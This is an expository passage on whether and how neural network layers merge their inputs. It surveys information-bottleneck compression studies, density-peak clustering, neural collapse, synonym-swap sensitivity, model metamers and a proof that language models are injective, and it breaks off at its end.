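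At w = 0.1, all four outputs are at least 16σ apart, so the noisy output identifies the input. By w = 1, the outputs for −3 and −1 have saturated and are only about 0.25σ apart, so they have nearly merged. The output for 1 joins them as w grows further. The final 0.81 bits are the entropy of splitting the four inputs into a group of three and a group of one, which is also the entropy of the label. In the training run, the two drops in information came after about 1,000 and 10,000 epochs.

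Without noise or bins, the four outputs differ at every nonzero weight, so the exact information is always 2 bits. But the binned entropy closely follows the noisy information. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had detected a real change, the tightening of clusters, but had wrongly described it as a loss of mutual information.

The noise level determines whether any compression is visible. The outputs for −1 and 1 are never more than about 0.39 apart, so noise with σ = 0.5 hides the difference between them throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with large noise the information only rises, as the two classes separate.

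### Clustering in larger networks

The same pattern appeared in the tanh network of the original experiment, trained with σ = 0.005. In a layer with three units, the states spread out until about epoch 28 and began to cluster at about epoch 80. The measured information rose as the states spread out and fell as they clustered.

States can cluster without saturation. A linear network also showed compression, because its narrowing layers projected the states into fewer dimensions. In a ReLU network, some states clustered at zero while others moved far along the positive axes. These two effects roughly cancelled, so the information changed little.

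Measuring the entropy of a whole layer with bins can miss clustering altogether. For an image network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues used just two bins per unit, negative and positive. The entropy stayed close to log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer throughout training, so nearly every image had its own combination of bins. In a layer with many units, two images get different combinations if even one unit falls on a different side of zero. Yet distances showed that, in the two fully connected layers, images of the same digit had moved closer together than images of different digits. The binned entropies of most single units in the first of these layers also fell during training.

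### How many inputs a measurement needs

The number of samples the noise method needs grows exponentially with the number of units. For the small tanh network, the theory of Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 × 10⁹ samples to guarantee an average error of at most about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits). They used 4 × 10⁶ after checking that adding more did not change the results, which supports the estimate but does not provide the theoretical guarantee.

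Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, first reduced the number of dimensions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. They then estimated the information from the codes. They found that a network trained on MNIST images went through several fitting and compression phases instead of one of each. These phases coincided with changes in how fast the training loss fell.

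The shortcut assumes that the data lie near a surface with few dimensions. Butakov and colleagues prove that it can fail badly without further assumptions, because even the linear code with the smallest reconstruction error can lose all the information of interest. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), another approach, an estimator developed for image networks, did not scale to the widths of standard designs such as VGG and ResNet.

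Binary units keep the information finite, but estimating it still requires enough data. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that 10,000 inputs give reliable entropy estimates for layers of up to about ten binary units, and 800 inputs for up to about seven. With N inputs, the estimate can't exceed log₂ N, and in wider layers it approaches that limit. They consider 60,000 images too few for a layer of 20 units.

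### Scaling the bins to the layer

Fixed bins cause a further problem in ReLU networks, whose activations have no upper limit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If the same bins have to cover every layer and epoch, all the activations in a layer where they are small can fall into the lowest bin.

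They instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They also tried adding noise for the analysis, scaled to the layer's largest activation. With either method, some ReLU networks compressed. Depending on the random initial weights, some networks compressed before fitting, some only fitted, and some did neither. Averaged over 50 networks, the information hardly changed. Networks using several other activation functions that do not saturate on both sides, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average.

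Using bins with equal numbers of values makes the measurement independent of overall scale, so it would give the same result for both of the rescaled networks in the earlier example. This helps when comparing designs. But the result would also stay the same if a layer shrank all its states towards zero by a factor of 1,000, even though noise of a fixed size would then make many of them indistinguishable. Adaptive and fixed methods therefore measure different things, and one is not simply a more accurate version of the other.

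### Evidence that compression accompanies generalisation

Chelombiev and colleagues provide some support for a link. They trained ReLU networks with weight decay (L2 regularisation), which penalises large weights. These networks compressed strongly late in training, and their test accuracy kept improving, with no sign of overfitting.

Because the researchers set the penalty themselves, this experiment can show that weight decay caused both changes, but not that compression improved accuracy, since smaller weights may improve generalisation in other ways. Across individual networks, generalisation correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers, and the output layer has to produce similar outputs for inputs of the same class anyway.

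de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, offer a broader version of the original claim. They propose that networks first fit the training data and then slowly coarse-grain it, forgetting details that do not matter. On their account, this second phase underlies three phenomena:

- grokking, in which a network starts to handle new inputs long after it has mastered the training data
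- double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again
- the fall in I(X;T) during training.

They trained small transformers on two exact problems, division modulo 96 and the multiplication table for permutations of five objects. In the division task, the training error almost vanished after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy did not peak until about 100,000. The information about the input began to fall around when the network began to generalise, and stopped falling when the test error vanished. In the permutation task, the fall began much later, at about 100,000 steps, and again coincided with the start of generalisation. They used no weight decay, so a penalty on the weights cannot explain the compression.

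The matching times make a connection plausible, but they come from two small tasks and do not show what caused what. Some other change in the weights could produce both compression and generalisation. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023), for example, explains two of the three phenomena without compression. In its account, networks learn some patterns quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones generalise better. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also do not state their estimator, bin width or noise level, so it is hard to know what kind of merging their curves measure.

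They suggest that training methods designed to promote compression might help networks generalise sooner. Such a method would also better test whether compression causes generalisation, provided it changed little besides compression.

### Networks that generalise without compression

Goldfeld and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim that generalisation requires compression. They retrained the small tanh network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented most units from saturating. The clusters and the compression disappeared, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the original network. The original network's test loss rose from about epoch 3,200 onwards, while two layers were still compressing, but the retrained network's test loss did not rise.

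The experiment shows that this network could solve the task without compression. It does not prove that compression was harmful, because the penalty also affected other things.

Saxe and colleagues found all four combinations of compression and generalisation:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network with most of the data | tanh network with 30% of the data |
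| Did not compress | ReLU network; a linear network | another linear network |

For the linear networks, the information can be calculated exactly once a noise level is assumed, so estimation error cannot explain those results. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, though it could still help in some networks.

Reversible networks give a different kind of counterexample, because their design rules out exact merging. A reversible block splits the state into two halves, a and b, and computes

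a′ = a + F(b)
b′ = b + G(a′)

Subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ then recovers a. This works for any F and G, including functions that merge inputs. The 2018 i-RevNet design also makes the steps between blocks invertible, so different images keep different states until the final classification step.

In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) note that reversible networks achieve state-of-the-art generalisation. Exact merging in the hidden layers is therefore unnecessary for good performance on realistic images. Near-merging is harder to rule out, because a reversible function can still bring states very close together, as dividing by 1,000 does. However, Adilova and colleagues consider these networks' capacity to form tight class clusters very limited.

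Generalisation requires a network to ignore some differences between inputs. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. As the network learned the relevant part, its information about the irrelevant part fell, but its total information about the input did not. Measuring only the total can therefore miss the selective loss that matters for the task.

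### Varying compression across hundreds of networks

Two studies from 2026 looked for a general relationship by training many networks. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with binary hidden units and mainly analysed layers narrow enough for their entropy to be estimated reliably. Most layers lost at least 25% of their peak information by the end of training. In one network that classified 96.8% of MNIST test images correctly, the last hidden layer's entropy was only slightly above log₂ 10, which suggests that the layer had nearly reduced the images to ten states, one for each digit.

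But compression had no consistent relationship with accuracy. For each design and dataset, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between a layer's final information and the network's accuracy on held-out images. The correlations ranged from −0.76, where networks with less information in the layer were more accurate, to 0.86, where they were less accurate. On the same dataset, some designs gave positive correlations and others gave negative ones. One reason is that a layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant details or by failing to learn the task.

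These networks also cast doubt on the original account's interpretation of the early rise in information as fitting. In the binary networks whose training curves Nothnagel and Geiger show, information was highest at the first epoch, because random weights produce varied patterns of zeros and ones. In a tanh network with small initial weights, activations start near zero and share a few bins. Part of the early rise in the binned curves may therefore come from activations spreading into more bins.

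Adilova and colleagues trained about 500 networks of eight kinds, including image networks and a small language model. They compared I(X;T) with a measure of how spread out each class is relative to the distances between classes. In one group of networks, the training objective rewarded low information and the network learned how much noise to add to each input's state. In that group, networks with tighter clusters tended to keep more information about the input. The rank correlation between information and spread was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data.

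Goldfeld and colleagues found that clustering reduces information, which seems to contradict this result, but they kept the noise fixed. These networks could reduce information just by adding noise, without bringing any states together. A fall in I(X;T) is therefore evidence of clustering only if the noise has stayed the same.

In their other networks, which had noise of a fixed relative size, Adilova and colleagues changed the clustering directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised it. This comes closer to a causal test than comparing networks that happen to differ in clustering. The strength of the term had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the clustering measure, but only −0.02 with training accuracy and 0.09 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Clustering could therefore vary a lot with little consistent effect on generalisation. The researchers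 discarded settings where training accuracy was too low, so the test did not cover extreme cases.

The correlation between information and clustering also changed with the training settings. It was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three sets of networks. Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation influences both quantities, but leave testing this to future work.

### Compressing the weights instead

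Merging on the training data can also be a form of memorisation. A layer could look up each training image in a table and output its label. This would reduce thousands of images to ten states, the ideal amount of compression for ten classes, but the layer would be useless for a new image. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal example of this kind. The usual measure treats the layer as fixed in advance and does not account for how much of the training set the layer's weights contain.

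Yang and colleagues therefore measure the complexity of the trained network itself. They divide the training set into blocks and predict each block's labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. They add up these bits over the whole training set and subtract the total for the same labels under the fully trained network. The difference, called the prequential regret, estimates how many bits the network had to learn from the labels.

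On the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between the regret and the generalisation error was above 0.9. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because each block tests the network on examples it has not yet seen. The result supports a link between generalisation and simple weights, but does not show whether the hidden layers merge inputs.

### What to report

A measurement of near-merging depends on four choices, which a reader needs in order to interpret or repeat it.

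| Choice | What to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level | The standard deviation, the typical distance between states, and whether the network was trained with the noise | Large noise hides differences that are present from the start; noise that changes during training can imitate clustering |
| Bin width | The number, range and spacing of the bins | Wide bins create merging in narrow layers; even two bins per unit can miss it in wide ones |
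| Sample size | The number of inputs N and the number of units in the layer | An estimate close to log₂ N may only mean that there are too few inputs |
| Normalisation | Whether the noise or bins are fixed or scaled to each layer and epoch | Fixed settings respond to changes of scale that leave the output unchanged; scaled settings can miss real contraction |

Repeating the measurement at several noise levels or bin widths shows the scale at which states merge, which a single setting cannot show. Distances within and between classes are a useful addition in wide layers, where entropy estimates are least reliable. Claims about generalisation should also include training and test accuracy, to distinguish a network that has discarded irrelevant details from one that has not learned the task.

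## Finding out what merged inputs have in common

Entropy and information estimates measure how much a layer merges its inputs, but not which differences it discards. Song and colleagues supposed that inputs with the same state share features. Researchers can check this by looking for natural groups among the states, comparing those groups with known classes, changing one part of an input to see whether the state changes, or building a new input that produces an existing state.

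### Density peaks

If a layer brings similar images together, their states should form dense regions with sparse regions between them. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, searched for such regions in ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. Their method needs no labels and, unlike k-means, does not require choosing the number of groups. It has five steps:

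1. For each image, find the k images with the nearest states (here k = 30) and the distance r to the farthest of them.
2. Estimate the density around the image as ρ = k/(Nωr^d). N is the number of images, d is the number of dimensions in which the states vary locally, and ω is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.
3. Call an image a peak if it has a higher density than all its k neighbours and is not among the k neighbours of any denser image.
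4. Assign every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
5. Find the densest point on the border between two peaks, called the saddle. Join the peaks if the density at the saddle is too close to the density at the peak.

The last step removes peaks that may be accidents of sampling. Two peaks stay separate only if

log ρ_peak − log ρ_saddle ≥ 2Z √[(4k + 2)/(k(k + 1))]

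where Z sets the level of confidence. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, the peak must be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle.

Doimo and colleagues applied this to 90,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 300 images from each of 300 classes. About 95% of ImageNet's images show either animals or artefacts (man-made objects). The table combines their results with later figures from *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025).

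| Layer | Main density peaks | Share of the 30 nearest images with the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Two: light images and dark images | near 0 |
| 34 | One | near 0 |
| 97 | Two: mostly animals and mostly artefacts | near 0 |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images | 10% |
| 145 | Smaller peaks, such as dogs and four-wheeled vehicles | 20% |
| 148 | More peaks, such as birds, ships and single classes | 50% |
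| 153 (output) | Roughly one for each class | 83% |

The animal and artefact peaks were far from pure. Doimo and colleagues compared the peaks with the image categories using the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether two groupings put the same pairs of images together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The index for the animal–artefact division reached only 0.22, which would mean that about 73% of the images were in the right peak if both peaks and both categories were the same size. After layer 142, this index fell to 0 because the two peaks had broken up, and the index for the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55.

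The heights of the saddles also show which groups are related, since a high saddle means two peaks are barely separated. At the output, joining the animal peaks in order of saddle height produced a tree that closely resembled biological classification. Mammals separated from other animals near the root, and similar dog breeds were on neighbouring branches.

### Why peaks can split when merged inputs cannot

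Inputs with exactly the same state at one layer also share a state at every later layer, but a density peak can split because the images in it have only similar states. In ResNet-152, the number of main peaks went from two to one, back to two, and then to hundreds. The layers after 142 receive only that layer's state, so the differences that separate a Samoyed from a keeshond at the output must already exist within the animal peak. The last layers enlarge these differences.

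Doimo also trained a linear probe on each layer's activations. The probes' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily through the network, even though the density peaks did not match the classes at all until near the end. So the early and middle layers were making the classes easier to separate long before each class had its own dense region.

These results complicate the idea that networks steadily merge inputs. The first 34 layers broke up a grouping by brightness that didn't help with the task. The last dozen layers brought images of the same class together and moved different classes apart. The number of groups counted at each layer would fall and then rise, even though no exactly merged inputs had separated.

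The change is not always late and sudden. With the same architecture, it was more gradual on CIFAR-10 and on a version of MNIST with small, randomly placed digits. In ordinary MNIST, 78% of an image's nearest neighbours by raw pixels already show the same digit. In a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, peaks for single classes appeared in the middle of the network.

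### What can go wrong with density peaks

The number of peaks depends on how one estimates density. At the input, Doimo found 4 peaks with k fixed at 30, but 49 with a method that chooses k separately for each image. An untrained ResNet-152 had about 50 to 100 peaks at every layer examined, so finding peaks does not show that a network has learned anything.

Peaks can also disappear without the images in them mixing. In VGG19, another image network, a pooling step moved an animal peak and an artefact peak closer together, and the algorithm then counted them as one.

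The method can also miss local order. In iGPT, a network trained to generate images without labels, about 35% of an image's nearest neighbours at layer 20 shared its class. But the density peaks did not match the classes, because no regions of lower density separated one class from another.

Inspecting an image's neighbours by eye can also mislead, because when states vary in many dimensions, a few of them can be near almost all the others. At layer 34 of ResNet-152, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Such images mostly showed simple shapes on plain backgrounds, so finding one among a photograph's neighbours reveals little about what the photograph shares with other images.

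### Spread within a class

With labels, a researcher can measure directly how tightly a layer groups each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, compared the spread of states within classes with the spread between them. For C classes, their measure is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C

Σ_W is the covariance of the states around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all other directions. With one unit and two classes, NC1 is half the variance within classes divided by the variance of the class means.

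Papyan, Han and Donoho trained several kinds of image classifier and continued well after the training error had reached about zero. At the last hidden layer, NC1 kept falling towards zero and the class means became equally far apart. They called these changes together neural collapse. In the limit of complete collapse, all training images of the same class would produce the same state at that layer.

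*A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2023) calculated nearly the same measure at every layer of trained classifiers and found that it fell by a roughly constant factor from one layer to the next. For example, if each layer halved the measure, ten layers would reduce it about a thousandfold. This steady decline is compatible with the sudden change in ResNet-152, because an image's nearest neighbours can belong to other classes until the spread within classes becomes small enough, and then quickly be replaced by images of its own class. The results may also differ because He and Su worked mostly with simpler datasets than ImageNet.

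NC1 does not measure merging itself, as three sets of states for two cats and two dogs show:

| Cats | Dogs | NC1 | Do the two cats have similar states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | −0.9 and −1.1 | 0.005 | They are 0.2 apart |
| 9.9 and 10.1 | −9.9 and −10.1 | 0.00005 | They are still 0.2 apart |
| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | (−1, 5) and (−1, −5) | 0 | They are 10 apart |

From the first row to the second, NC1 falls a hundredfold only because the classes move apart. In the last row, NC1 is zero because the cats differ only in a direction where the class means are the same. This second problem matters most in wide layers. The means of ten classes differ in at most nine directions, so in a layer of 512 units NC1 leaves out variation in at least 503 directions. Reporting the ordinary distances within classes alongside NC1 avoids both problems.

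Collapse on training images also does not necessarily extend to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that test images did not collapse in the same way. In 2026 experiments by Adilova and colleagues, changing the strength of clustering had little consistent effect on generalisation, which also suggests caution in inferring generalisation from clustering.

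A low NC1, even on test images, shows only that images of cats produce similar states in the directions that separate classes. The reason could be the cats' faces, their fur or the sofas they sit on.

### Swapping synonyms in artificial data

Nobody can list all the changes to a photograph that leave its correct label unaffected. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* by generating data from a random grammar, called the random hierarchy model. Each class can appear as any of m strings of s high-level features, each of those features as any of m strings of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Strings that stand for the same thing are synonyms, and no string has two meanings.

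A small example with pairs of symbols (s = 2), two synonyms (m = 2) and two levels (L = 2) might contain these rules:

- class 1 → xy or yx
- x → ab or ca
- y → bb or ac

The input abbb stands for xy, so it belongs to class 1. Replacing ab with its synonym ca is a level-1 swap and gives cabb, which still stands for xy. Replacing xy with yx is a level-2 swap and could turn abbb into bbab. Neither swap changes the class.

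A network could solve the task by merging synonyms one level at a time. Replacing each pair with the feature it stands for would halve the length of the input, and repeating this would eventually leave only the class. To find out whether networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the sensitivity of layer k to level-l swaps:

S = average of ‖f(x) − f(Px)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here f(x) is the state of input x at layer k, Px is the same input with every level-l string replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input. The value is 1 if the swap changes the state as much as replacing the entire input would, and 0 if the layer merges the synonyms. Dividing by the distance between unrelated inputs is important because an untrained network can contract all states toward each other.

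One experiment used inputs of eight symbols, with eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels. The convolutional network had four layers, with filters that covered exactly one pair at a time. After enough training, sensitivity to level-1 swaps disappeared from layer 2 onwards, sensitivity to level-2 swaps from layer 3 onwards, and sensitivity to level-3 swaps at layer 4. Each layer after the first therefore merged one more level of synonyms.

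The first layer could not do this because one weighted sum usually cannot give the same value to all the synonyms of every feature. Here the sum would have to satisfy 56 conditions with only 16 weights.

### How many examples this merging needs

The network became insensitive to all three kinds of swap at about the same size of training set, which was also the size at which it learned the task. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

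P* = n_c·m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. For the network with eight classes, P* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about 0.02% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The formula follows from how easily one can recognise synonyms by counting. At any position in the input, two synonyms occur equally often in each class, while strings with different meanings usually don't. Let v be the number of different features at each level, so that there are mv strings. The rules provide m^L ways of getting from a class to a string at a given position, or m^L/(mv) ways per string on average. Random variation in this number makes the class frequencies of different strings differ by a relative amount of about

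√(mv/m^L)

A training set of P examples contains about P/(n_c·mv) examples with a given class and string, so the measured frequencies have a relative error of about

√(n_c·mv/P)

The differences become visible when the error is no larger than they are. Setting the two expressions equal gives P = n_c·m^L.

To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every string was equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. Two-layer networks failed even with the original rules, unless they trained on a large fraction of the possible inputs.

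*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from roughly m^L examples. The proof covers networks whose structure matches a known hierarchy, and leaves open the case where the hierarchy's structure is unknown.

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) extends the model by spacing out the informative features so that they can move slightly without changing the class, much as small shifts and distortions usually don't change what a picture shows. Networks became insensitive to these movements at the same training-set size at which they became insensitive to synonym swaps.

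Low sensitivity can be misleading. Because S compares squared distances, a value of 0.01 means the swap still moves the state about a tenth as far as an unrelated input would, and a later layer could amplify that difference. A layer can also have zero sensitivity because it discards too much. In the small example, a layer that recorded only whether the first pair meant x or y would not change under any level-1 swap, but it would also merge xy with xx. Replacing a string with one that has a different meaning is a useful control, because the state should then change.

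With real data, the researcher has to decide what counts as a synonym. Replacing "big" with "large" preserves the meaning of most sentences, but it changes the meaning of "my big sister".

### Building an input with the same state

The procedures described so far compare inputs from a dataset, but a researcher can also search all possible inputs for one that nearly reproduces a given state. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues call such an input a model metamer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour.

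Their method for images has four steps:

1. Record the activations A that a natural image produces at the chosen layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise and record its activations A′ at the same layer.
3. Change the pixels step by step to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, without changing the network's weights. Feather and colleagues used 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of random pairs of images and the network gives both images the same class.

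The match is never exact, so this tests whether inputs nearly merge. If no connection bypasses the chosen layer, all later layers also receive nearly the same values. In networks with residual connections, Feather and colleagues therefore matched activations only where all the branches had rejoined.

Online participants sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognised natural images at least as well as people in an earlier laboratory version of the task, who had recognised about 89%. Metamers from early layers usually resembled the original image and were easy to recognise. For all ten standard networks, people were worse at recognising metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers correctly.

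Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people had to identify one of 793 words. Networks trained without human labels showed the same decline, so training on those labels did not cause it.

This limits what one can learn from a group of natural images. If all the photographs with a certain state show dogs, "dog" describes those photographs well, but a pattern that no person would call a dog can have nearly the same state. Even a layer that gives every photograph in a dataset a clearly different state can have a noise-like metamer for each one.

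Much of this merging is specific to one network. Other networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. How well other networks recognised a network's metamers strongly predicted how well people did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several networks at once are easier to recognise. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, also made metamers more recognisable to people and other networks. Even then, people recognised late-layer metamers less reliably than natural images.

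### What a search for metamers can miss

The result of the search depends on its starting point. In the folding network described earlier, the inputs 0.2 and 0.8 have the same state at layer 2. A search for a metamer of 0.2 moves down to 0.8 if it starts from 0.9, but if it starts from 0.3, it moves down to 0.2 and only recovers the original input.

Starting the search from noise also favours images that look like noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not sample all metamers evenly. A metamer shows that the layer nearly merges two particular inputs, but it may not be typical of all the inputs that produce that state. Favouring smooth images during the search made the metamers easier to recognise but hid some of the differences the test was meant to reveal.

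A search can also fail even when metamers exist. A ReLU unit that is off has a slope of zero, so the search has no gradient to follow to switch it on. Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the slope as 1 for every unit in the layer they were matching. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the approach to networks that process graphs (points and the connections between them).

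Testing a network's metamers on people shows where the network merges inputs that people distinguish, but not which inputs people merge. To study the latter, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, changed images along directions taken from a network's layers and used people's responses to find where each change became noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes based on low-level features than to those based on high-level features. Kamao and colleagues concluded that the network matched human vision less well at the low level, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch in late layers. However, the tasks differed, since Kamao and colleagues tested whether people noticed a change and Feather and colleagues tested whether they recognised an object.

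### Same class scores, different picture

Metamers can look like natural images rather than noise. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an invertible network, in which every final state corresponds to exactly one input. One part of the final state holds the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of image A with the ignored part of image B and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like B but had the same scores as A for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

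The network was a reasonably good classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on the ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A step-by-step search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, although the scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues call it excessive invariance when a network gives the same result for inputs that a person would put in different classes. This is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice changes the result.

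They trace the problem to the training objective. Let Z_s be the class scores and Z_n the ignored part. Because the network is invertible, the two together contain all the information about the label Y that the input X contains:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z_s) + I(Y;Z_n|Z_s)

Ordinary training increases only I(Y;Z_s). Once the scores predict the training labels well, training does not reward the network for using further evidence, such as an animal's shape when its texture is already enough to predict the label.

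The effect was clear in an artificial task where the network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network was right every time on ordinary data, yet moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one could leave its prediction unchanged. A second classifier, trained on the ignored part, did not make this mistake. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore proposed a training method that removes information about the label from the ignored part, so that the class scores have to contain it.

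The invertible network's hidden layers never merged A with the new picture. Their representations became equal only when the classifier dropped the ignored part, so identical outputs don't show that a hidden layer merged the inputs. The recombined pictures may also be unlike any input the network would receive in practice, because the class scores and the ignored part are not independent in real images.

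### When an intervention is necessary

Under the conditions given earlier, inputs with exactly equal states always produce identical outputs, but the later layers may not be responding to a property that a person would recognise or name.

Suppose a layer groups photographs of boats, most of which also show water. The following claims about this group need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
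|---|---|
| The images in the group tend to show water | A comparison with how often water appears in the whole dataset |
| The layer's state depends on the water | Edited photographs in which only the water changes |
| Later layers use the information about water | A change to that part of the state, followed by a check of the output |
| Differences within the group don't affect the output | A replacement of each state with the group's average, followed by a check of the output |

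Editing the photograph can show that the layer responds to water, but the edit may change many parts of the state at once. To test whether later layers use the information about water, a researcher has to change the state directly. One way is to find a direction in which the states of images with and without water differ, move the state of a boat photograph along it, and run the remaining layers. If the score for "boat" falls, the later layers depend on that direction.

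Replacing one image's whole state at a layer with another's reveals nothing new if the network is deterministic and nothing bypasses the layer. The network then gives the other image's output, which the researcher could get by running that image normally. To learn more, the researcher has to replace only part of the state or use a state such as the group's average.

An altered state may be one that no real input produces, and the output could change for that reason alone. A basic control is to move the state the same distance in random directions. The direction being tested may also carry information about something that accompanies water, such as a blue background, so the researcher should test it on images that contain only one of the two.

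## Testing whether language models merge prompts

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which keep a separate state for each token and update each state at every layer. A step called attention lets each token's state take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's state can depend on the whole prompt. The model uses that state to predict the next token.

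Before the first layer, the last-token state depends only on the last token and its position. "The cat slept" and "the dog slept" therefore start with the same last-token state, and attention then makes the two states differ. This is consistent with the rule that merged inputs stay merged, because the first layer also receives the states of "cat" and "dog", which differ. Two prompts have merged at a middle layer only if their states match at every position. At the final layer, a match at the last token alone gives both prompts the same next-token prediction.

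### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, no two prompts up to a decoder-only transformer's maximum length have the same last-token state in the final layer. This holds even though LayerNorm and other parts of the transformer can merge inputs. The theorem assumes that the model starts with random weights and is trained for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

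The proof has five steps:

1. The last-token state is an analytic function of the weights. A function is analytic if a power series, such as 1 + x + x²/2 + … for eˣ, gives its exact value near every point. Attention, LayerNorm and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are all analytic, and combining analytic functions gives another one. ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at zero.
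2. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is also an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle. A circle has no area, so a random point in the plane has probability zero of landing exactly on it.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in the last token, one can switch off every layer, so that only the last token and its position determine the state. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the last position.
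4. Any given pair of prompts therefore collides with probability zero. The number of pairs is finite, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
5. Training does not change this, because the weights still have a continuous distribution after each step.

The fifth step needs a proof because training could move many starting weights onto the few that cause collisions. For example, if a model has one weight θ and the loss is θ²/2, a gradient step of size 1 sends every starting value to θ − θ = 0. A step of size 0.5 halves θ, so a range of starting values becomes a range half as wide.

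With many weights, the determinant of I − η∇²L measures how much a step of size η stretches or shrinks small volumes, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Nikolaou and colleagues calculated this determinant with all weights set to zero and got

(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

Here d is the number of units in a state, and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for step sizes below 1. The determinant is also an analytic function of the weights, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume. A training step therefore reshapes small regions of weights without flattening them almost everywhere.

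The theorem also covers training on small batches of examples. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to the last-token states of every layer, and to other smooth training methods under similar assumptions.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a finite set of prompts. If the inputs could be any vectors instead of tokens, the model would have to merge some of them, because a continuous function cannot map every long input to a different state when the state has fewer dimensions than the input.

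It also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. A computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, and a finite set of points has no volume, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any stored network. Von Strauss acknowledges this and calls the theory an idealisation. The theory also leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in training.

Other conditions concern the model's design:

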